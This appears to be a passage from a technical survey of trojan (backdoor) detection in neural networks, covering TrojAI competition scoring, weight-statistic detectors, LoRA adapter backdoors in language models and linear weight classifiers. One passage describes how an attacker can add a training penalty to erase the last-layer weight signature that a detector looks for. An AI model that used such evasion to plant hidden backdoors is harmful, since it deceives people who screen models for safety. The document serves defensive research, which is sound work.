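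Small training sets hurt some methods more than others. A meta-classifier can learn very little from two labelled models, whereas trigger inversion may need them only to set a threshold. A detector's lower score in a later round could therefore be due to too few training examples rather than better-hidden trojans.

### How much a small test set blurs the score

Some test sets were also small. The language-model round of April 2024 had 12 test models. If six were clean and six trojaned, the AUC was based on only 36 pairs of one clean and one trojaned model. Moving a single trojaned model from the top of the ranking to the bottom would put six of those pairs in the wrong order and lower the AUC by 0.17.

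James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a standard formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a measured AUC of $A$ on $n$ trojaned and $n$ clean models, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)\,(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}{n^2}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Here $Q_1$ estimates how often two random trojaned models both score above the same clean one, and $Q_2$ estimates how often one trojaned model scores above two random clean ones. These terms are needed because one badly scored model affects every pair it belongs to, so the pairs are not independent.

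With $A = 0.90$ and $n = 6$, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. The top of the fraction comes to 0.344, and dividing by 36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.098. The same calculation for other rounds, assuming that half of each test set was trojaned, gives:

| Round | Test models | Standard error of a measured AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 0.098 |
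| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.047 |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.019 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | 0.015 |

For an AUC of 0.90, a rough 95% confidence interval of two standard errors each way is 0.86 to 0.94 with 288 models and 0.70 to 1.10 with 12. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the formula is only a rough guide for a set this small. Still, an AUC of 0.90 on 12 models could come from either an excellent detector or a mediocre one.

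Comparing two detectors on the same test set is somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because both are scored on the same hard models and some of the chance variation cancels out. But the standard error accounts only for chance in which models ended up in the test set, not for changes in how an attacker builds them.

### When few models are trojaned

NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores describe a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality. One difference from real use is that about half the models in TrojAI's collection were trojaned. Nobody knows the share among models that organisations download, but it is presumably far lower.

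A hypothetical detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On a test set with 100 models of each kind, it raises 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If an organisation uses it to check 10,000 downloaded models, of which 1% are trojaned, it catches 90 of the 100 trojaned models but also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are then correct.

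In general, if a share $\pi$ of models is trojaned, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

AUC does not depend on $\pi$, so this detector would have the same expected AUC in both settings.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful because it raises the probability of a trojan from 1% to 15%. That may justify a slower and more expensive examination, but it would be a poor reason to discard the model.

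For half of the alarms to be right at $\pi = 1\%$, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of clean models. TrojAI's test sets were too small to confirm a rate that low. The largest had 504 models, about 252 of them clean. Even if a detector flagged none of those 252, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

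## How can statistics of the weights reveal a trojan?

Poisoned examples change a network's weights in ways that clean examples would not, and some of those changes remain when training ends. Weight analysis uses summary statistics of the trained weights to look for these changes.

Computing statistics of the weights is usually fast. In six of seven later rounds, ICSI's detector classified the whole set of test models in 9 to 50 minutes. In the other, the second object detection round, it took about 34 hours because it computed many more features, including singular values for many weight matrices.

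### Why planting a trojan changes the weights

The clearest explanation concerns the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features $z$, and the last layer multiplies each row by $z$ to get that class's score. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what a trojan does to these rows. For a single example, a training step changes the row for class $i$ by

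$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others.

Suppose the classes are stop, speed limit and yield, and the attacker has labelled a triggered stop sign "speed limit". The network still gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The differences $y_i - \hat{y}_i$ are −0.8 for stop, 0.9 for speed limit and −0.1 for yield. With $z = (2, 0, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the speed limit row gains (0.18, 0, 0.09), the stop row loses (0.16, 0, 0.08) and the yield row loses (0.02, 0, 0.01).

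The difference is positive only for the labeled class, so training adds to an ordinary row only on pictures of its own class. If the trigger is global, training also adds to the target's row on triggered pictures of every other class. Most image networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each addition raises the row's weights or leaves them unchanged. The target's row should therefore end up with an unusually high average weight.

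Fields and colleagues test for this with Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding one outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row and sort the averages from the smallest, $w_{(1)}$, to the largest, $w_{(C)}$. Then they compute

$$Q = \frac{w_{(C)} - w_{(C-1)}}{w_{(C)} - w_{(1)}}.$$

If five rows average 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.014 and 0.030, then $Q$ is 0.016/0.020, or 0.8. For a model with eight classes, a $Q$ above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. A buyer can run this test without other models for comparison, although labelled models help set a better threshold.

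On a set of 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI image classifiers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The test did worse on models with Instagram-filter triggers. At a false alarm rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but its table gives 16.3%.

The argument depends on the trigger being global, meaning that it affects every class. If the yellow square affects only stop signs, the speed limit row gains from one extra class instead of all of them. Trojaned models make up about a quarter of this set and half of TrojAI's whole collection, presumably because Fields and colleagues left out trojans that attack only one or two classes.

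The test can also fail if the target row's average would be unusually low without the trojan. In one trojaned age classifier, the target row's average was higher and the other rows' averages were lower than in a clean version of the model, but the target row still didn't stand out.

An attacker who knows about the test can train against it. Fields and colleagues tried this on German traffic signs by adding a penalty on the gap between the target row's average weight and that of the whole layer. This removed the outlier and lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, which many attackers would accept. The penalty left a new trace, a large group of weights in the target row with almost the same small negative value. But Fields and colleagues found it by eye, knowing which penalty they had used, and a more careful attacker could probably avoid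 leaving it.

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same shift in language models that classify program code and found none. They suggest that larger models spread the trojan over more weights, and that a trigger such as a line of dead code requires only small changes. The first explanation can't account for all their results, because in some models they froze every layer except the last, which confined the trojan to that layer. Another possible reason is that many language models allow negative features before the last layer, so the argument from ReLU doesn't hold for them.

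### From a whole network to one row of numbers

A trojan can change any layer, so most weight analysis detectors in TrojAI used more than the last layer. ICSI's pipeline computes a set of statistics for every layer, joins them into one vector per model, and trains a classifier on the vectors of labelled models. With 20 statistics per layer and 50 layers, each vector has 1,000 numbers.

ICSI also computes statistics for individual channels, which are slices of a layer's weights. These statistics can reveal a local change that an average over the whole layer would hide. But a layer with 512 channels then contributes 10,240 numbers instead of 20, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid fitting chance patterns.

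The classifier is usually a random forest or gradient-boosted trees. Both combine many decision trees, each of which sorts models by a series of questions such as "is the largest weight in layer 12 above 0.4?". A random forest trains its trees on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. Trees suit this task because they only compare each number with a threshold, so the features don't need to be on the same scale.

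To see what the features measure, take a layer with only four weights and two small changes to it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Several features use a matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which are its stretching factors. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, but they are easier to find for the matrices here. A $2 \times 2$ matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ elsewhere stretches the direction $(1, 1)$ by $a + b$ and the direction $(1, -1)$ by $a - b$. These factors are 1.4 and 1.0 for $W'$ and 1.0 and 1.4 for $W''$, so the two matrices have the same singular values.

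| Feature | Formula | $W$ | $W'$ | $W''$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $\mu$ | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i$ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation $s$ | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - \mu)^2}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Kurtosis | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{w_i - \mu}{s}\right)^4$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L1 norm | $\sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert$ | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | 1.41 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
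| Singular values | $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.4, 1.0 | 1.4, 1.0 |
| Nuclear norm | $\sum_k \sigma_k$ | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \,/\, \sigma_1^2$ | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Condition number | $\sigma_{\max} / \sigma_{\min}$ | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, with $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The first change moves the mean but not the standard deviation, and the second does the reverse. Both changes produce the same singular values, because each strengthens one direction by 0.4. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of the distribution are, stays the same in both cases. Since the defender doesn't know how a trojan has altered the weights, detectors compute many features, and the classifier learns which ones to use.

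The stable rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly. It falls from 2 to 1.51 because one direction is now stronger than the rest. A trojan might have this effect if it adds one strong rule connecting the trigger to the target.

In a large layer, a detector can use the top few singular values or the empirical spectral density, which is the distribution of all the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which the detector first has to flatten into a matrix. An array of 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 weights can become a 64 × 147 matrix or a 3 × 3,136 matrix, and the two have different singular values. The mean, standard deviation and Frobenius norm are the same either way.

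Some detectors also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss $L$:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i \, \partial w_j}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. For a loss of $3w_1^2 + 0.5w_2^2$, they are 6 and 1. Changing $w_1$ from 0 to 0.1 raises this loss by 0.03, while the same change to $w_2$ raises it by 0.005. A trojan can alter this curvature. But the loss depends on examples, so a detector has to run the model to estimate the Hessian. Using these features is therefore not strictly weight analysis.

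Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington used a similar pipeline. Their features are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights, histograms of the weights and of their absolute values, and the top singular values of convolutional layers. They tried small neural networks and two existing time-series methods, InceptionTime and ROCKET, as classifiers. They also propose screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then examining the suspicious ones with trigger inversion, which would supply the candidate trigger that weight analysis can't.

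ICSI's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 depending on the round, so the usefulness of these statistics varies a lot with the models.

### Two studies that rank the features differently

LoRA adapters show more directly which features of the weights reveal a trojan. An adapter changes a language model by adding a matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to some of its weight matrices, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller than the original matrices. The adapter contains only this change, so a detector doesn't have to separate it from the original weights.

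Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues computed five statistics for each of four matrices in each adapter (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). A classifier on these 20 numbers separated 50 clean from 50 trojaned test adapters perfectly for each of three language models. Used alone, the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value were the weakest features, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65. Kurtosis, spectral entropy and the largest singular value's share of the total scored 0.75 to 0.98.

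*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Its best feature, which measures how much the Frobenius norm, adjusted for matrix size, varies across an adapter's 196 matrices, had an AUC of 1.00 on its own. Most measures of how much a few singular values dominate had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

The choice of clean adapters probably explains some of the disagreement. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight different datasets, so the norms would differ between tasks even without a trojan. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, all the adapters learned the same task, so a small increase in the norm is easier to see. A buyer who screens adapters for many tasks is closer to the first situation.

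The second study's perfect score also depends on only four clean adapters, and the detection threshold is the highest value among them. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding that value and causing a false alarm.

### Swapping two hidden units

Another advantage of many of these statistics is that they ignore the order of a network's hidden units. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Unit A has input weights (1, 2) and output weight 4, and unit B has input weights (3, −1) and output weight 5. For the input (1, 1), unit A computes 3 and unit B computes 2, so the output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22.

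If unit B is listed first, the output is 5 × 2 + 4 × 3, which is still 22, and the two networks give the same output for every other input too. But the list of weights has changed from (1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5) to (3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4), with a different number in every position. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer with 10 hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's behaviour.

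A classifier that treats the third weight of every model as the same feature has a problem, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn similar units in a different order. An attacker can also shuffle the units on purpose without reducing the network's accuracy.

The mean, standard deviation, histograms and norms of a whole layer all survive a swap, because they don't depend on where each weight is. Singular values survive too. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows, then $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, and

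$$(PW)^\top (PW) = W^\top P^\top P\, W = W^\top W.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are therefore unchanged, as are the stable rank, the condition number, the spectral entropy and the Hessian's eigenvalues. Statistics for separate channels keep their values but change order, so the value for channel 7 may now be the value for channel 12. A detector can sort the weights or channels to get a fixed order, but it then loses track of which weights belong together.

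Classifiers can sometimes detect trojans from raw weights without correcting for their order. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, reports an experiment with small networks that imitate simple electronic devices. In the trojaned version, a secret sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs. Clemens trained classifiers on 800 clean and 800 trojaned networks, giving them all 4,364 weights of each network as a plain list. The simplest method, naive Bayes, reached 99% or 100% accuracy on three of the five devices. On the other two, the best accuracies were 71% and 55%, where guessing would score 50%. Clemens counts the 71% result as a success, which seems generous.

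Naive Bayes treats each weight separately, so it may be detecting a change in the overall distribution of weights. If trojaned networks have slightly larger weights throughout a layer, the difference appears at every position, regardless of how the units are ordered.

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, treated the rows and columns of a layer as unordered collections. They fitted a statistical model to the last layer of 18 clean face recognition networks and flagged any network whose rows or columns were improbable under the model. This method needs no trojaned examples. It had an AUC of 1.0 on 12 other clean networks and 22 trojaned ones.

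However, all these networks began as copies of the same pre-trained model, so their weights were probably already close to one another. The defender also needs clean training data to produce the reference networks, which a buyer in TrojAI's threat model doesn't have.

### Matrix factorisation

*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) uses an algorithm to find the features. Because layers differ in size, the method first multiplies each layer's weights by a random matrix that reduces them to 2,000 numbers. It uses the last 30 layers, so every model becomes a table of 30 × 2,000 numbers, whatever its architecture. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, then reduces the 30 rows to 10 while keeping 90% of the variation.

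The next step is independent vector analysis, a method that other researchers often use to compare brain scans. It treats the table $X^{[k]}$ of model $k$ as a mixture of hidden signals:

$$X^{[k]} = A^{[k]} S^{[k]}.$$

The rows of $S^{[k]}$ are the signals and $A^{[k]}$ describes how they mix. The algorithm analyses all the models together, looking for signals that are independent of one another within a model but related to the matching signals in other models. A random forest then classifies each model from its signals.

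This detector had an AUC of 0.91 on 50 small digit classifiers and 0.89 on the 144 test models of TrojAI's first object detection round. In *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, Hossain and Oates (2024) added signals from two related factorisations, which raised the AUCs to 0.98 and 0.97. On the 100 test models of Round 1, the new version had an AUC of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.31, slightly better than the round's pass mark of 0.3465. However, Hossain and Oates scored it themselves on public models rather than through NIST's test server.

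The Round 1 result is surprising because the random matrix multiplies each position by different numbers, so swapping two hidden units changes the features. Those models also started from separate random weights, so there is no reason to expect their units to be in the same order. One possible explanation is that the random forest uses the layer's Frobenius norm, which is the length of the vector of its weights. Random projection roughly preserves that length, and swapping units does not change it.

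### Networks with the symmetry built in

SRI wanted a detector that could learn its own features from the weights and still ignore the order of the units. Its starting point was a simple question: what must a function of three inputs look like if reordering them never changes the result? Up to second order, any smooth function has the Taylor series

$$f(x_0, x_1, x_2) = a + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

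This has one coefficient $a$, three coefficients $b_i$ and nine coefficients $c_{ij}$, or 13 in total (counting $c_{01}$ and $c_{10}$ separately). Swapping any two inputs must not change the result, so all three $b_i$ must be equal. For the same reason, the squares must all have the same coefficient, $c_0$, and the products of two different inputs must all have the same coefficient, $c_1$. These two coefficients can differ, because no reordering of the inputs turns a square into a product of different inputs.

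Only four free coefficients remain. If $S$ is the sum of the inputs and $T$ is the sum of their squares, the function becomes

$$f = a + bS + c_1 S^2 + (c_0 - c_1)\,T.$$

For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, in any order, $S$ is 7 and $T$ is 21. With 100 inputs, the unrestricted function would have 10,101 coefficients, while the symmetric one still has four. This helps when few models are available to train the detector, because it doesn't have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant.

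A weight matrix has two orders to ignore, one for its rows and one for its columns. SRI handles this with sums of products such as

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_l X_{ik} X_{lk} X_{lj},$$

which is the matrix product $XX^\top X$. If someone reorders the rows or columns of $X$, those of $Y$ change in the same way, and averaging over all entries at the end removes the order completely. The singular values of $Y$ are the cubes of those of $X$, so this step makes the strongest directions stand out more. SRI places such sums between ordinary trainable layers and stacks several of these blocks into a deep network.

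SRI submitted two kinds of detector built this way. One received 100-bin histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, and the other received the raw weights. Both also ignored the order of the layers, which was meant to help with unfamiliar architectures.

| Round | Input | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | Histograms | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Histograms | 0.88 | 0.45 |
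| Image classification, September 2022 | Histograms | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | Histograms | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | Histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 |

In the PDF malware round, cyber-pdf-dec2022, a detector using raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, while one using histograms of the weights reached 0.67. A histogram records how many weights of each size a layer has but not how they are arranged, so two layers with the same histogram can compute very different functions. The detector using raw weights could also learn from their arrangement.

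SRI tried raw weights only in this round, because the round's models have just a few small layers. The detector stores many intermediate values for every weight. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, these values do not fit into 24 GB of graphics memory.

ICSI's hand-built statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 in the same round, so the result doesn't show that learned features are better in general. SRI suggests that ignoring the order of the layers may have hurt its detectors, and that histograms may capture too little. The first explanation is plausible, because a change that is suspicious in the last layer may be normal in the first, and these detectors had no information about which layer a histogram came from.

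SRI also applied the same kind of network to gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This requires running the model on inputs that carry possible triggers. Using gradients instead of histograms of the weights raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 in the image classification round and from 0.67 to 0.91 in the PDF malware round. In the second object detection round, the AUC with gradients was 0.51, no better than chance. SRI suggests that the inputs may have failed to set off the trojans, or that the round's many kinds of trigger left inconsistent traces in the weights.

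## Can a linear classifier separate clean from trojaned weights?

The simplest way to use every weight in a model is to multiply each one by a coefficient and add up the products, with the coefficients chosen so that the total is high for trojaned models and low for clean ones. Huster, Lin and colleagues tried this on six TrojAI rounds in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). Their detector had an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00 in five rounds and 0.52, about chance, in the other. Most of the researchers worked at Peraton Labs, and IARPA funded the research.

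In the image classification round of September 2022, the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned ResNets' weights overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. This was surprising because a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect its weights to be larger. A random forest given a separate norm for each tensor (a block of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix or its list of biases) reached 64% accuracy on held-out models. So the separate norms contained information that the average lost, and the raw weights might contain more.

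### One coefficient for each weight

The detector first flattens each model, which means placing all its tensors end to end in a fixed order. Model $i$ becomes one long vector $x_i$, and logistic regression turns it into a trojan probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x_i + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one coefficient per weight and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled models, the same measure TrojAI originally used to score detectors.

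The points where $w^\top x + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, between the models that the detector classifies as clean and those it classifies as trojaned.

Each position in the weight vector has to hold the same parameter in every model, so each architecture needs its own classifier. If a few tensors differ in size between models of the same architecture, Huster and colleagues leave them out. This often removes the last layer, whose size depends on the number of classes. In the September 2022 round, the number of classes ranged from 10 to 120, so the detector's success there probably doesn't depend on the last-layer signature that Fields and colleagues described.

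A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for logistic regression to handle well with a few dozen models. The full procedure therefore adjusts the weights and then discards nearly all of them:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, if all the models began as copies of it.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. Sort the numbers within each tensor, if the models began from random weights.
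4. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models.
5. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 best single weights.
6. Fit the logistic regression to these 1,000 numbers.

Huster and colleagues explain the selection before the adjustments, but the adjustments need whole tensors, so they have to come before step 5.

Step 4 stops large tensors from crowding out small ones. A language model might have 20 million weights in the table that represents its vocabulary and only 64 in a normalisation layer. Even if the 64 are more informative, the large table has far more weights that could look informative by chance. To choose the tensors, the detector trains a separate logistic regression on each one and measures its AUC on held-out training models.

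Step 5 scores each weight $k$ by how far its own AUC is from chance:

$$\sigma_k = \left|\, \text{AUC}_k - 0.5 \,\right|.$$

Huster and colleagues fit a one-variable logistic regression to get this AUC. This can only keep or reverse the order of the models, so $\sigma_k$ measures how well the weight itself ranks them. A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because its coefficient can be negative. Ranking weights by their correlation with the label worked slightly less well.

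### Subtracting and sorting, by example

As an invented example, suppose a public model has a tensor with the weights (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.80), and three people fine-tune it. Model B's owner trains for longer than the other two.

| Model | Weights after fine-tuning | Change from the reference | Change divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 0.51, −0.21, 0.11, 0.79 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 1.00, −1.00, 1.00, −1.00 |
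| B, clean | 0.53, −0.23, 0.13, 0.77 | 0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03 | 1.00, −1.00, 1.00, −1.00 |
| C, trojaned | 0.51, −0.21, 0.12, 0.78 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.63, −0.63, 1.26, −1.26 |

No threshold on the third weight separates C from the clean models, because C's value of 0.12 lies between their values of 0.11 and 0.13. Subtracting the reference alone doesn't help, because C's difference of 0.02 still lies between 0.01 and 0.03. After the division, A and B both have 1.00 and C has 1.26, so a threshold between those two values separates C from the clean models.

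Subtraction alone can never make models separable, because the constant $b$ can absorb it. If $r$ is the reference, then

$$w^\top (x - r) + b = w^\top x + (b - w^\top r).$$

Division alone doesn't help in the example either. Dividing each unsubtracted tensor by its own standard deviation gives third weights of 0.29, 0.34 and 0.32, with C still in the middle. The standard deviation is determined by the original weights because they are so much larger than the changes. If the reference is subtracted first, the division corrects for how far each model has moved from it.

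Sorting addresses permutation symmetry, the fact that a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output. Suppose one clean tensor is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), another is (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4), and a trojaned one is (0.2, 0.7, −0.1). Before sorting, the trojaned tensor's first weight, 0.2, lies between the clean tensors' first weights, −0.1 and 0.4. Sorting gives (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4) for both clean tensors and (−0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the trojaned one, so the last weight separates the trojaned tensor from the clean ones.

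In a sorted tensor, each position is a quantile, from the minimum through the median to the maximum, and each is available as a feature. A linear classifier on sorted weights therefore resembles detectors that use summary statistics or histograms, except that it learns which parts of the distribution matter. Sorting removes information about which weights belong to the same unit. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along different dimensions, using singular vectors, and matching units across models, but none of these reliably beat plain sorting.

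### Any labelling can look separable

With enough weights, a linear classifier can perfectly separate its training models even if they are labeled at random, so perfect separation doesn't necessarily mean it has learned anything about trojans.

To see why, pick any target score $c_i$ for each of $n$ models, positive for those labelled trojaned and negative for the rest. Separating them only requires a solution to

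$$w^\top x_i + b = c_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

With $d$ weights, these are $n$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$, a solution exists for every choice of scores unless the models' weight vectors are affinely dependent. For example, a straight line can split three points on a page according to any labelling, as long as the points don't all lie on one line.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. The share of all possible labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

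$$2^{\,1-n} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For four models and two weights, this gives 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. For 1,000 weights, the share is 100% up to 1,001 models and still 50% at 2,002. The September 2022 round had about 96 training models per architecture, so even after discarding all but 1,000 weights, the detector can fit any labelling of those models.

Once a hyperplane separates the training models, doubling $w$ and $b$ pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, so the coefficients would grow without limit during fitting. Logistic regression therefore needs a penalty on large coefficients, called regularisation. Huster and colleagues tried regularisation strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$. For each strength, they held out a random 10% of the training models 30 times, then kept the strength with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models.

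### The best of a million useless weights

Choosing 1,000 weights from millions creates a second way to be fooled. Suppose there are 24 clean and 24 trojaned models, and a million independent weights that have nothing to do with trojans. The AUC of any one weight then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{49}{12 \times 24 \times 24}} \approx 0.084.$$

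Among a million uninformative weights, the most extreme AUC would typically be about 0.89. A normal approximation puts it 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, at 0.91, which is slightly too high because the exact distribution of an AUC has thinner tails. The thousandth-best weight would still have an AUC of about 0.77 (or 0.23, which is just as good), so all 1,000 selected weights would look informative by chance.

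On new models, these weights would score 0.5 on average, so a test on properly separate models would reveal the problem. But if someone selects the weights using all 48 models, then holds out five and trains the classifier on the other 43, the selection has already used the labels of the five. The classifier could then score very well on those five even if the weights contain only noise. To avoid this, the tester has to repeat steps 4 and 5 for every split, using only the models in the training set.

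A real network's weights depend on one another, which reduces the effective number of draws. But many networks have far more than a million weights.

This error can't have affected the results on TrojAI's leaderboard, because nobody outside NIST had the test models or their labels. Huster and colleagues also ran tests on other collections, and they don't state whether they repeated the selection for every split. Their weakest results suggest that they did. Without sorting, the detector had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.44 on two sets of 250 models. If the selection had used the held-out labels, even useless weights would have produced scores well above chance.

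### Results on six TrojAI rounds

Huster and colleagues used every round that was still open and had at least 40 training models per architecture. The table compares their base version, which subtracts a reference and doesn't sort, with the best competing entry on the leaderboard. Each pair of results lists the AUC, then the cross-entropy.

| Round | Training models per architecture | Linear detector | Best other entry |
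|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 72 | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.17 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 96 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.29 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 40 | 0.52 / 1.14 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 119 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 40 | 0.97 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.34 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 111 | 0.89 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.06 |

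The linear detector had the best AUC in one round and tied for the best in two others. This is a strong result for such a simple method, because competitors often adapted their methods to each round while Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round. The detector still had to be retrained on labelled models from each round. In Randomized LavaWorld, it ranked models well, but its cross-entropy was no better than that of always answering 0.5, so it must have made some very confident mistakes.

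Raw weights had no clear advantage over hand-built statistics. Reese and colleagues list results in four of these rounds for ICSI's detector, which uses statistics of each layer. The linear detector scored slightly higher in question answering (0.97 against 0.95), and the two were nearly equal in LavaWorld. ICSI's detector scored higher in Randomized LavaWorld (0.95 against 0.89) and in the second object detection round (0.75 against 0.52).

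Huster and colleagues also submitted six variants, which help to show what each step contributes. These are the AUCs in four of the rounds:

| Version | Object detection, Aug 2022 | Image classification, Sep 2022 | Question answering | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Without the reference | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Without choosing tensors | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
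| With sorting | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| With sorting, one divisor for the whole model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| With sorting, without the reference | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| With sorting, without the reference or any division | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Subtracting the reference helped in the three rounds that used fine-tuned models. It made no difference in Randomized LavaWorld, presumably because those agents began from random weights and had no common reference to subtract. Choosing tensors helped most in question answering and Randomized LavaWorld. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.017 for an AUC of 0.96 on 144 test models, as in the first object detection round.

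Sorting reduced the AUC in question answering from 0.97 to 0.81 when the detector normalized each tensor separately. Fine-tuned models inherit the order of their units from the reference, so sorting discards useful information about position and fixes nothing. With sorting, the AUC was still 0.95 when the detector divided all of a model's weights by a single number. Dividing each tensor separately probably hides how much each layer changed relative to the others, which leaves little to detect once sorting has also removed the positions.

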